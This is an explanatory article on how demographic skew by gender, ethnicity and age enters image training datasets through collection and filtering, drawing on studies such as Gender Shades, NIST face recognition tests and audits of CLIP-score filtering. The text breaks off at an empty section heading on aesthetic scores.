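# Demographic imbalance in image training datasets: how gender, ethnicity and age skew arises and how data cleansing can correct it

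## What demographic imbalance is and why it is studied

Demographic imbalance in an image dataset is a mismatch between the people its images show and the people its makers mean it to cover. A demographic group here means people who share a gender, ethnicity, skin tone or age band, as recorded or as a viewer perceives it. An intersectional group, such as women over 60, combines two or more of these attributes. Developers use image datasets to train face recognition systems, image generators and diagnostic software, and many of these datasets contain too few women, older people, children or people with darker skin. Researchers study the imbalance because a system can work well on average and still fail far more often for one of these groups. One response is data cleansing, in which developers remove, relabel, resample, weight or add images before training.

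Demographic imbalance takes two forms. Representation imbalance is a difference between a group's share of the images and its share in the target distribution, such as equal shares or census shares. Association imbalance is a difference in what the groups appear with. A dataset in which half the people are women still has association imbalance if most of the women stand in kitchens and most of the men sit in offices. Both forms have formal measures, and correcting one can leave the other unchanged.

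### How a small group comes to have a higher error

An image model is a large function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the model produces an output for each image, a loss function scores how far that output lies from the correct answer, and an optimisation procedure nudges the parameters so that the average loss falls. Group size enters through that average. If group *g* supplies a share *p*<sub>g</sub> of the images and has a mean loss *L*<sub>g</sub>, training lowers

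*L* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub> + …

In a dataset with 95% of its images from group A and 5% from group B, a parameter change that lowers A's mean loss by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.15 changes the average loss by −0.0095 + 0.0075 = −0.002. The average improves, so training favours the change, even though B's loss rises fifteen times as much as A's falls.

A model sacrifices accuracy on a smaller group for accuracy on a larger one only when it cannot fit both. A large network can often bring the loss close to zero on every training image, but it may still have too few examples of the smaller group to generalize well. Fifty photographs of older women cannot cover the full range of their faces, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, so a model that fits all fifty perfectly may fail on the next one. In simple statistical estimates, uncertainty shrinks with the square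 root of the number of examples, so a group with a hundredth of the images has ten times the uncertainty. Repeating the fifty photographs twenty times would increase their weight in the average loss but add no variety.

Neither mechanism makes a gap inevitable, because much of what a network learns from one group, such as where the eyes and mouth are, also applies to others.

Skew can also occur in the test set, a separate collection of labelled images that developers hold back to measure errors. Unlike skew in the training set, it does not change the model, but it makes the model's failures hard to detect. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that was long the standard test for face recognition, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One well-known system scored 97.35% on it with no breakdown by race or gender, as Buolamwini and Gebru noted in *Gender Shades*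 (2018). An overall score can hide a high error rate for a small group. A model that fails on half of a group making up 5% of the test, and on 1% of everyone else, still scores about 96.5%.

### The tasks and their errors

In face recognition, a network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called a template, and comparing two templates gives a similarity score. Verification compares two images, such as a traveller's face and a passport photograph, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it.

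A search compares one photograph, the probe, with a whole database. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people absent from the database that still return somebody, and the false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them. These definitions follow *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated in December 2025. Raising the threshold, the minimum similarity score for a match, reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A system usually applies one threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the picture. If the scores between different people are higher in one group, that group gets more false matches.

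Attribute classification assigns a label, such as a gender or an age band, to the person in an image. A model can be accurate overall but do poorly on one group, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

Image-text models learn from captioned images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a text matches an image, and developers use it both as a classifier and as a filter for building other datasets. Association imbalance matters here because it can skew the scores. For example, a photograph of a woman in a white coat might score higher for "nurse" than for "doctor". Image generators make pictures from text. A prompt such as "a portrait of an engineer" has no single correct output, so researchers count the demographic groups in many outputs and compare their shares with a target.

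In medical diagnosis, a model gives each scan or photograph a score for a disease. The usual summary of its performance is AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so two groups can have the same AUROC even when a shared threshold misses more disease in one of them.

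### Gender Shades

The study that made intersectional testing common dealt with attribute classification. Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, first examined two existing test sets, IJB-A and Adience. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A.

They then built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they picked for the number of women in parliament and for contrast in skin tone. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, with types I to III counting as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this set. In April and May 2017 the two researchers ran three commercial gender classifiers on it, with these error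 rates:

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The paper labels these figures "1-PPV" (one minus the positive predictive value), but its text describes them as the share of each group's faces that were assigned the wrong gender. Its South African numbers are consistent only with the description in the text.

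Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, which gave little indication of the differences between groups. Breaking the results down by gender or skin type alone would not have revealed the pattern either, because Face++ was most accurate on darker-skinned men but did very badly on darker-skinned women.

Differences in picture quality could also have explained the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose portraits had consistent lighting and pose and covered a wide range of skin types. In this group, Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of darker women but no men or lighter women. This result considerably weakens the picture-quality explanation, but it does not establish that training data caused the errors, because none of the three companies' documentation described its training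 images. The researchers suggested that the errors might come from facial geometry or styles of gender presentation that correlate with skin tone and were under-represented in the training data.

### Face recognition in 2026

Those products are long out of date, and recognition has improved a great deal since. Patrick Grother works on NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which tests algorithms that developers submit. In his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), he put the success rate of a search at 100%, provided that the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. He listed demographics among the remaining caveats, along with twins, obstructed faces and deliberate attacks.

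Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that the ranking of the leading developers changed in the September 2026 verification results, but the gaps between demographic groups persisted.

Grother illustrated the size of these differences with results for men aged 20 to 35 from one algorithm by the developer Innovatrics. NIST fixed a single threshold with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. At that threshold, the algorithm falsely matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, two born in Ghana about once in 1,550, and two born in Vietnam about once in 1,600. The threshold, which looks strict on average, produced false matches about fifteen times as often for the Ghanaian pairs as for the Polish pairs.

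Gaps in search can be wider. Among the examples highlighted in NIST's guide, East Asian women drew false positives about 200 times as often as East European women, and West African women about 19 times as often. In a third example, the rate was no more than three times as high. The database's makeup can explain part of such a gap, because a group with more entries offers more chances for a false match. NIST's test database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, a ratio of 3.4, which accounts for only a small part of a 200-fold difference. It held only 10,675 West African women, so their higher rate arose despite fewer chances for a false match.

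Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest algorithms for age estimation, a form of attribute prediction, had both lower average errors and smaller demographic gaps in NIST's May 2026 results. These gains do not necessarily extend to other tasks.

### The test of UK police face search

British police search the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the system. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, gives the full results. The laboratory tested the algorithm then in use, made by Cognitec. It reused images from a 2022 collection showing 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and searched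 for them among about 180,000 custody images, with about 30,000 for each combination of two genders and three ethnicities.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so the groups barely differed on that measure. Differences between the groups appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Group | Volunteers | Searches returning a wrong person, threshold 0.8 | Searches finding the right person, threshold 0.9 |
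|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The middle column of rates covers people who were not in the database. The false positive rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 to 76. At 0.9, no group had any false positives, but there were more missed identifications, most of all among Black men. The groups are small, and the rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but the difference between that rate and the rate for Black men is well beyond what chance would explain.

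When police search a face database, a false positive may make a suspect of someone already in it. Which groups are wrongly matched most often depends on whom the police search for as well as on the algorithm. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%.

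The government responded by procuring a new algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant demographic variation. The choice of setting was already controversial. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told it of the bias earlier.

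### Why an error gap does not identify its cause

The error gaps in the table above may partly reflect Cognitec's training data, but they do not by themselves show that the data caused them. The laboratory tested a finished product and did not examine the images used to train it.

The two kinds of error tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* ties false negatives strongly to photography: poor lighting underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall and very short people at an angle. More training images of a group would not fix these problems. False positives occur even between excellent photographs, when an algorithm produces higher scores for one group than for another. NIST names under-representation in the training data as a possible reason. A network trained on few faces from a group may learn few of the features that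 distinguish its members, and so place their templates close together.

Face recognition may also make more errors on some groups because their faces are more alike. Apple warns that Face ID is more likely to accept the wrong person among twins and siblings who look alike, and among children under 13, whose distinct features may not have fully developed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists biased training data as one source of bias, along with numerous external factors that are harder to control.

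To separate these causes, researchers have to train the same model on two datasets that differ only in their demographic mix and test both versions on the same images. This shows whether balanced data closes the gap, which audits of finished products cannot determine.

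## How skew enters when images are collected

Developers usually build training sets from pictures that already exist, rather than photographing people themselves. They gather these pictures from search engines, lists of celebrities, photo-sharing sites, government files or copies of the web. Each source contains some groups more often than others. Even a random sample of online photographs would not be a random sample of people. As Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) note in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, online images are "in some sense curated", because the subject or somebody else wanted them there.

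### Image search engines

A developer can collect labelled pictures quickly by typing "nurse" into a search engine, downloading the results and labelling them all "nurse". The gender mix then depends on which pictures the engine ranks highest. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared women's share of the people in such images with their share of each job in US labour statistics. In July 2013, the researchers downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations, and three online workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. The researchers dropped searches that returned too few people, ambiguous figures or many workers pictured with clients, which left 45 occupations for the comparison.

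The results contained slightly too few women overall. In an occupation that was half female, women would appear in about 45% of the images (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%), though the fitted odds ratio of 0.77 implies 43.5%. The results also exaggerated existing ratios, so a mostly male occupation looked even more male. Both effects reduced women's share in male-dominated jobs, but they roughly cancelled out in female-dominated ones.

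The evidence for exaggeration is the weaker of the two. Kay and colleagues tested for it by comparing an S-shaped curve, which pushes lopsided occupations further towards the extremes, with a curve that doesn't. The S-shaped curve fitted better, but only with a p-value of 0.06. A Pew Research Center study (2018) suggests the opposite. According to HR Dive, one gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs Pew studied, but dominated only 21% of the image searches.

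Later studies also found that women were underrepresented in image search results. In August 2020 Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, which included occupations and roles such as "neighbour". They could match 685 occupations to US labour statistics. Converted to percentages, their scores give an average male share of about 54% in the statistics and 57.5% in the images. The male skew also appeared when they ran the searches from five other countries. *An Image of Society* (2021) reports search results with 42% women for a field that is 50% women, and with 16% people of colour for an occupation that is 22% people of colour.

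Search results can also create association imbalance. In a study by Kay and colleagues, raters judged the people pictured to be more professional, competent and trustworthy when they matched the majority gender of the occupation. Many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were sexualised caricatures.

### Human checkers

Search results contain many irrelevant pictures, so developers often pay people to check them. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes this process for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images released in 2009. Its makers took a list of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and queried several search engines for each one. Only about 10% of the results were accurate, so online workers compared the candidates for each noun with its definition and clicked on every image that fitted. An image entered the dataset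 once enough workers had accepted it.

Checkers tend to answer "yes" when asked whether an image shows something, and Yang and colleagues argue that they do so more readily when the image fits a stereotype. They cite another experiment by Kay and colleagues, who showed participants eight search results for an occupation, varying the gender mix, and asked them to pick one to illustrate the occupation in a business presentation. Participants tended to pick someone of the gender that dominated the occupation, even after the researchers controlled for how professional, attractive or competent the person looked. In the fitted model, when one gender held 90% of the jobs, the odds of participants picking an image were about twice as high if it showed that gender.

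The experiment makes a stereotype effect in ImageNet's checks plausible but does not measure one, because picking the best of eight pictures is a different task from accepting or rejecting each one. Even a mild effect would add to the search engine's skew. Suppose women make up 25% of the suitable search results for a job, and checkers accept 90% of the pictures of men but 80% of those of women. Women would then make up about 23% of the accepted pictures.

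Search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, so a search for "Bahamian" tends to produce people in traditional costume, and ImageNet's "mother" category mostly contains women holding children. Even perfect checking would not remove this skew, because the pictures do match the word.

### What the ImageNet audit found

*Auditing ImageNet* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2019) measured the outcome of this process by running a face detector and automatic age and gender classifiers on two parts of ImageNet. One was the training set of the 2012 ImageNet challenge, whose 1,000 categories became a standard starting point for training image models. The other was the set of images filed under "person". The table gives each group's share of the detected faces.

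| Apparent age | Men, challenge set | Women, challenge set | Men, "person" images | Women, "person" images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 4.06% | 3.01% | 3.35% | 1.66% |
| 15–29 | 27.11% | 23.72% | 24.63% | 16.95% |
| 30–44 | 17.81% | 9.02% | 21.02% | 7.36% |
| 45–59 | 8.48% | 5.08% | 16.87% | 3.70% |
| 60 and over | 0.91% | 0.80% | 3.02% | 1.44% |
| All ages | 58.38% | 41.62% | 68.89% | 31.11% |

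People over 60 made up 1.71% of the faces in the challenge set. The gender gap also varied with age. In the challenge set, women made up 47% of the faces aged 15 to 29 but only 34% of those aged 30 to 44. In the "person" images, women made up 18% of the faces aged 45 to 59.

Only three of the challenge set's 1,000 categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Most other people in the set just happened to be in a picture of something else. This produced odd associations between gender and subject. Of the faces in pictures of barracouta, a fish, 94% appeared male, while 88% of those in pictures of golden retrievers appeared female. In general, the categories with the highest share of male-appearing faces were fish, sports and firearms, and those with the highest share of female-appearing faces were clothing and dogs.

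The classifiers' errors affect these figures. On a separate test set, the gender classifier was right for 94.15% of men and 88.04% of women, so it probably undercounted women. If the same error rates held on ImageNet, the true female share of the challenge set would be about 43.5%, still less than half. The gender classifier's average accuracy was only 69% for darker-skinned women. The age estimates were off by an average of 8.4 years for people over 60, so the 1.71% figure is approximate.

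### Lists of celebrities

Training a face recognition model requires many photographs of each person, correctly labeled with their name. Celebrities are a convenient source because the web has many captioned pictures of them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe in *MS-Celeb-1M* how Microsoft built one of the largest such datasets. They selected real people from Freebase, a public database of facts, ranked them by how often they appeared on the web, and kept the top million. They collected about 10 million images of the 100,000 highest-ranked people.

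This method over-represents the people who are mentioned most on the web. Mentions are very unequal even within the list. Over 90% of the million people on it had fewer than 30 web mentions, while the most famous had over a million. Guo and colleagues did not try to balance the list, and wrote that its large scale guaranteed diversity.

Guo and colleagues reported more women than men in their list of a million names, but a cleaned version of their dataset, MS1MV2, which many developers used to train face recognition models, has far fewer women. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) reports that it is only about 27% female. The top 100,000 names may have been more male than the full list, or the men may have had more usable photographs. The original count also left out anyone whose gender Freebase did not record, which could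 have distorted it.

VGGFace2, another widely used set, contains 3.31 million images of 9,131 celebrities, collected from Google. *VGGFace2* (2017) reports that the dataset is 59.3% male and acknowledges that the distribution of celebrities and public figures limited its ethnic balance. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020) used a race classifier on VGGFace2 and MS1MV2 and found that Caucasian was the dominant group in both.

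Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M after it emerged that some of the "celebrities" were just people whose work required an online presence. Copies still circulate, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that researchers used the images to build datasets for studying fairness, including Racial Faces in the Wild and BUPT-Balancedface. Balancing such a dataset changes each group's share, but most of the people in it are still those who were prominent online.

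### Why age skews differently from gender

A dataset with nearly equal numbers of men and women can still contain mostly young women and middle-aged men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, measured this pattern using celebrities' birth dates and the dates of their photographs, rather than estimating ages from faces. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. The most common age for women was between 20 and 29 in all three collections. For men it was 40 on IMDb and 50 in Google Images.

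Women looked younger than men in Google image results for thousands of ordinary social categories, as well as in images of celebrities. In UTKFace, a research dataset of faces from across the web, the difference was 5.12 years. The US workforce has no systematic age difference of this kind, according to census data.

Age skew arises partly because age, unlike gender, changes over a person's life. Most pictures of a celebrity come from the years when photographers were most interested in them, and for actresses those years tend to come early. Few people are famous as children, and many appear in public less often in old age. Choosing equal numbers of male and female names would therefore not correct the age skew. A developer would also have to select photographs by the person's age in each one.

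A model can learn the skew in its training images. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) trained a network to estimate age from IMDb pictures of popular actors, in which the women were younger than the men. When they tested it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in every age band, the network tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's, which suggests that it was using gender to estimate age.

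### Older face datasets compared

In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) compiled the composition of several face datasets then in common use. The table covers the four for which they gave complete age bands.

| Dataset | Women | Darker skin | Aged 0–12 | Aged 20–30 | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-C | 37.4% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| UTKFace | 47.8% | 35.6% | 15.3% | 33.6% | 10.1% |
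| AgeDB | 40.6% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 17.5% | 22.9% |
| IMDB-Face | 45.0% | 12.0% | 4.4% | 36.5% | 1.7% |

The most consistent skew is toward light skin. Lighter-skinned faces make up more than 80% of three of these four sets, and also of Labeled Faces in the Wild, PubFig and CelebA. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the method for separating darker from lighter skin varied between datasets. The gender balance varies more. Labeled Faces in the Wild is mostly male, but women make up 58.1% of CelebA, so celebrity pictures do not always underrepresent women.

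The datasets differ most in age. AgeDB has many older people and almost no children, while IMDB-Face has few of either. Combining datasets could therefore fill some gaps in age, but it would do little to balance skin tone, because nearly all of them are skewed in the same direction.

### Photo-sharing sites

Photo-sharing sites contain pictures of people who are not famous, including users' friends and families. Merler and colleagues used one such site, Flickr, for their dataset Diversity in Faces, which annotates about a million faces. They chose Flickr because its pictures were varied and many had licences that allowed reuse, but they acknowledged that its users are not a representative group. Photo-sharing sites over-represent the people their users know and the places they visit.

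FFHQ, a set of high-quality face images that developers use to train image generators, also comes from Flickr. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) compared it with three newer datasets of people. They ran the automatic classifier FairFace on each dataset and used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the age, race and gender shares were from equal. The divergence is 0 when all shares are equal and 0.37, using natural logarithms, when two groups are split 90 to 10.

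| Dataset | Average distance from equal shares |
|---|---|
| FFHQ | 0.449 |
| EasyPortrait | 0.508 |
| SHHQ | 0.533 |
| CosmicMan-HQ | 0.576 |

The three newer sets were further from equal shares than FFHQ, the oldest of the four. The scores depend on a classifier that may make more mistakes on some groups than on others. For age, even a perfectly representative sample of a country would score above 0, the score for equal shares, because a population does not divide evenly into age bands.

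### Police and passport photographs

Police and passport photographs are better controlled than web images, with a plain background and a face turned towards the camera, and they come with reliable names. But most developers cannot get them. Guo and colleagues said they used celebrities partly because security agencies may hold many labelled faces but cannot share them publicly.

One collection of mugshot-style pictures that researchers do use is MORPH. Albiero and colleagues list its two main parts:

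| Group | People | Images | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 8,864 | 36,836 | 69% |
| African-American women | 1,500 | 5,782 | 11% |
| Caucasian men | 2,132 | 8,005 | 15% |
| Caucasian women | 637 | 2,606 | 5% |

A police collection contains the people whom officers arrested and photographed, so its makeup depends on policing practice as well as the local population. The ethnic skew here is almost the reverse of that in celebrity datasets, while the shortage of women is worse. Ages run from about 16 to 70, so young children are missing.

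A passport collection probably has a different skew. It contains photographs of whoever applied for a passport, so it can include babies and very old people but would tend to miss those who never travel abroad. Adding police photographs to a celebrity dataset might add many Black men but far fewer Black women.

### Web crawls and English captions

Training an image-text model such as CLIP takes far more pictures than developers can easily find by searching for a list of names or terms. They instead start from a web crawl, a bulk copy of web pages made by software that follows links, and extract images with their captions. The dataset can include only people whose pictures somebody put online with a caption. If the developers then keep only English captions, they also lose many pictures of people from the non-English-speaking world.

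LAION-5B, a very large public dataset of this type, contains 2.32 billion pairs with English captions and 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, according to *LAION-5B* (2022). Spanish accounts for 6.6% of the non-English pairs, or about 150 million, so there are about 16 English pairs for every Spanish one.

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, traced English-captioned images to countries. They searched three large datasets, including a cleaned-up version of LAION's English subset, for captions that mentioned one of 20 common things, such as a house, a road or a wedding dress. A language model picked out place names and matched them to countries, and a separate classifier checked that the object was in the picture. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images they could place, Africa for 3.8% and South America for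 1.8%.

In the LAION data, a country's share of images correlated much more strongly with its total economic output (0.84) than with its number of internet users (0.34) or its population (0.26). A populous country can therefore supply few images even if many of its people are online.

The regional mix varies considerably with caption language. In Spanish captions, South America's share rose to 26.4%. The Spanish part of LAION-5B is a sixteenth the size of the English part, but if these shares held across the whole dataset, it would contain nearly as many South American images. A developer who dropped it would then lose about half of the South American images in the two parts combined.

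A country can have more images in a dataset than another country but less variety among them. Norway appeared more often than Mexico in the LAION data, but its images were less diverse and mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges.

More than half of the captions named no place, and these results may not hold for those images. Basu and colleagues counted objects and places, so their figures are only indirect evidence about people. A photograph of a London street can show someone of any ethnicity, or nobody. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) provides more direct evidence by examining a web-crawled dataset before and after automatic filtering. Even before filtering, most of the images fell into the group that the researchers' method classed as White.

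## How filtering web images changes who remains

A web crawl contains more image-caption pairs than developers want to train on, and many of the captions have little to do with their pictures. Developers therefore use automatic filters to discard most pairs. If a filter discards images of some groups at a higher rate than images of others, it changes the demographic mix of the crawl.

### From web page to training set

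DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filtering methods, has one of the better-documented pipelines. Its developers started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted images with alt text, the description a page provides for people who cannot see the picture. They downloaded the images, deleted duplicates and anything that overlapped with their test sets, and used classifiers to remove sexual and toxic material. This left 12.8 billion image-text pairs, which they named CommonPool. To make a training set, they scored how well each caption matched its image and kept the best matches.

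The first filtering step can exclude people because of how website owners write alt text. *Who's in and who's out?* cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 10.9% had uninformative text such as "blank". Many site owners also write alt text to rank higher in search results, so it may not describe the image.

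The matching step removes far more. DataComp's standard version discards 70% of the pairs, and the developers of LAION-5B kept about 5.9 billion of 50 billion pairs.

### The CLIP score

CLIP contains one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. During training, OpenAI adjusted the networks so that an image and its own caption produced arrows pointing in similar directions, while mismatched pairs pointed in different ones. For an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v*, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

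score = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A pair stays in the dataset if its score is above a threshold. DataComp's developers set the threshold to keep the top 30% of pairs, which put it at 0.243 for the larger of the two CLIP models they used.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and English text, so it may give an accurate Thai caption a low score because it has learned little Thai. Developers still filter with CLIP because it works well on standard benchmarks. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tested a filter based on how informative each caption was, but this filter did not outperform filtering by CLIP score.

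### Women and men before and after the filter

Rachel Hong and three colleagues audited this filter on a small version of CommonPool, where it kept 3.84 million of 12.8 million pairs. They compared pass rates, the share of each group's images that the filter kept. To infer gender and age, they ran 100,000 of the images through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service. It found faces in about 18,000, and they analysed the roughly 11,000 with exactly one face.

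Before the filter, images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1%. After it, they outnumbered them by 63.9%. The male pass rate was only about 3.8 percentage points higher, but what matters for the dataset is the ratio between the two pass rates:

- The male-to-female ratio rose from 1.421 to 1.639, which is a factor of 1.153.
- Filtering multiplies that ratio by the male pass rate divided by the female pass rate, so the male rate must be 1.153 times the female rate.
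- If the two rates also differ by 3.8 points, the female rate is 3.8 / 0.153, or about 25%, and the male rate is about 29%.

Women's share of these faces fell from 41.3% to 37.9%. The difference in pass rates is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues use the term exclusion amplification for this pattern, in which a group that is already scarce in the raw data loses a larger fraction of its images. A second filter with the same ratio of pass rates would compound the effect, raising the male-to-female ratio from 1.64 to 1.89. A feedback loop can also arise when a model helps select its own training data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) acknowledges that self-filtering tends to select samples that confirm what the model has already learned, and that mixing in other data only partly solves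 the problem.

Hong and colleagues repeated the gender comparison with a different labelling method. They used CLIP embeddings to compare each face with a database of 597 people who had reported their own gender and race, and assigned a gender only if the seven most similar faces all had the same gender label. The filter kept 608 of 2,444 female images (24.9%) and 847 of 3,070 male images (27.6%). The gap is in the same direction but smaller, and at a little over two standard errors it is weaker evidence on its own.

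### Age, ethnicity and language

The gender gap reversed with age. Female images were more numerous and passed the filter more often among faces that Rekognition estimated to be under 20, while male images were more numerous and passed more often above that age. By removing young men and older women at higher rates, the filter strengthened the age skew common in online pictures, where women tend to be younger than men.

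Among the ethnic clusters, the Black cluster had the highest pass rate, followed by the Latino, White and Asian clusters. About 35% of images in the Black male cluster and 29% in the Black female cluster passed. Exclusion amplification would have given the White cluster the highest pass rate, since it made up 66.8% of the labelled faces, so these results do not support the idea that the filter always favours the largest group. The ethnicity labels are rough, however, because the method correctly identified only 65% of Latino women in a validation test.

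The filter kept English captions more often than others. English made up 35.5% of a sample of 100,000 captions, and 48% of the English captions passed, compared with 30% of all image-caption pairs. This implies that only about 20% of non-English captions passed and that English's share rose to about 57%. Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the next-highest pass rates. Images from websites in non-Western countries tended to have low pass rates. Among English captions alone, this gap shrank and some non-Western regions did well, so language probably explains much of the geographic skew.

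The researchers also searched the captions for identity words. Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than those with other identity words. Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate. This result can differ from the results for faces because captions with the word "woman" are usually in English and describe a person, whereas many pictures of women have captions that are neither in English nor about a person.

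Filtering can also create association imbalance. Captions containing "queen" or "girl" were more likely to pass the filter if they also contained a term for women, such as "she" or "female". Captions containing "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they contained a term for men.

### Why the groups pass at different rates

Hong and colleagues caution that their labels are inferred and that the pass rates do not show what caused the gaps. Rekognition's labelling mistakes are probably not random. If it mislabelled women more often in certain kinds of picture, and those pictures also had unusual pass rates, the errors could have widened or narrowed the measured gap. Random mistakes would have narrowed it, so the true gap would be larger.

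Pass rates may also differ between groups because the groups appear on different kinds of website. Images from stock-photo sites had a pass rate 20 percentage points above any other category, plausibly because sellers describe their pictures literally so that buyers can find them. A group that often appears in stock photos would therefore pass more often even if CLIP scored all groups alike. Researchers could test whether CLIP scores groups differently by changing only the person in a picture and keeping the caption the same, but the audit did not include this test.

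Women are scarcer in the filtered data whatever the cause, so the cause matters less to people training on the data than to people trying to repair the filter. Better captions would help if the problem were poor alt text, but might do little if CLIP gave lower scores to pictures of older women even when their captions were good.

### Safety filters and face checks

Safety filters can also remove images of some groups more than others. OpenAI found that one of its own filters removed more images of women. Filters that screen captions for toxic language carry a similar risk, because earlier research found that hate-speech classifiers were more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive.

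Developers of face datasets usually run a face detector to locate and crop each face, so any face it misses is left out of the dataset. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) tested commercial detectors on simulated faces and found that they missed darker-skinned faces more often and, to a lesser extent, older ones. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) used deliberately degraded images and found an error of 8.5% for lighter skin and 9.7% for darker skin. Among younger and middle-aged men, the error was 35% higher for those with darker skin.

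Both tests are old, and even errors of this size would barely change the mix of skin tones in a dataset. If a detector dropped 8.5% of lighter-skinned faces and 9.7% of darker-skinned ones, a darker-skinned group that began with 20% of the images would end with 19.8%. The CLIP filter had a much larger effect because it discarded most of the images and its pass rates differed between groups by a larger factor.

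Developers can also filter faces by quality. A draft of the international standard for face image quality, ISO/IEC 29794-5, requires scores to be "insensitive to demographic factors". However, as *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) points out, the standard's measures of exposure and dynamic range use the skin of the face, so a well-lit photograph of a dark-skinned person might score as underexposed. The paper proposes using the white of the eye instead and reports similar performance. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) tested all the standard's measures by age, gender and skin tone and found that specific ones needed attention. Developers could therefore leave out the biased measures and still filter by quality.

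### Aesthetic scores

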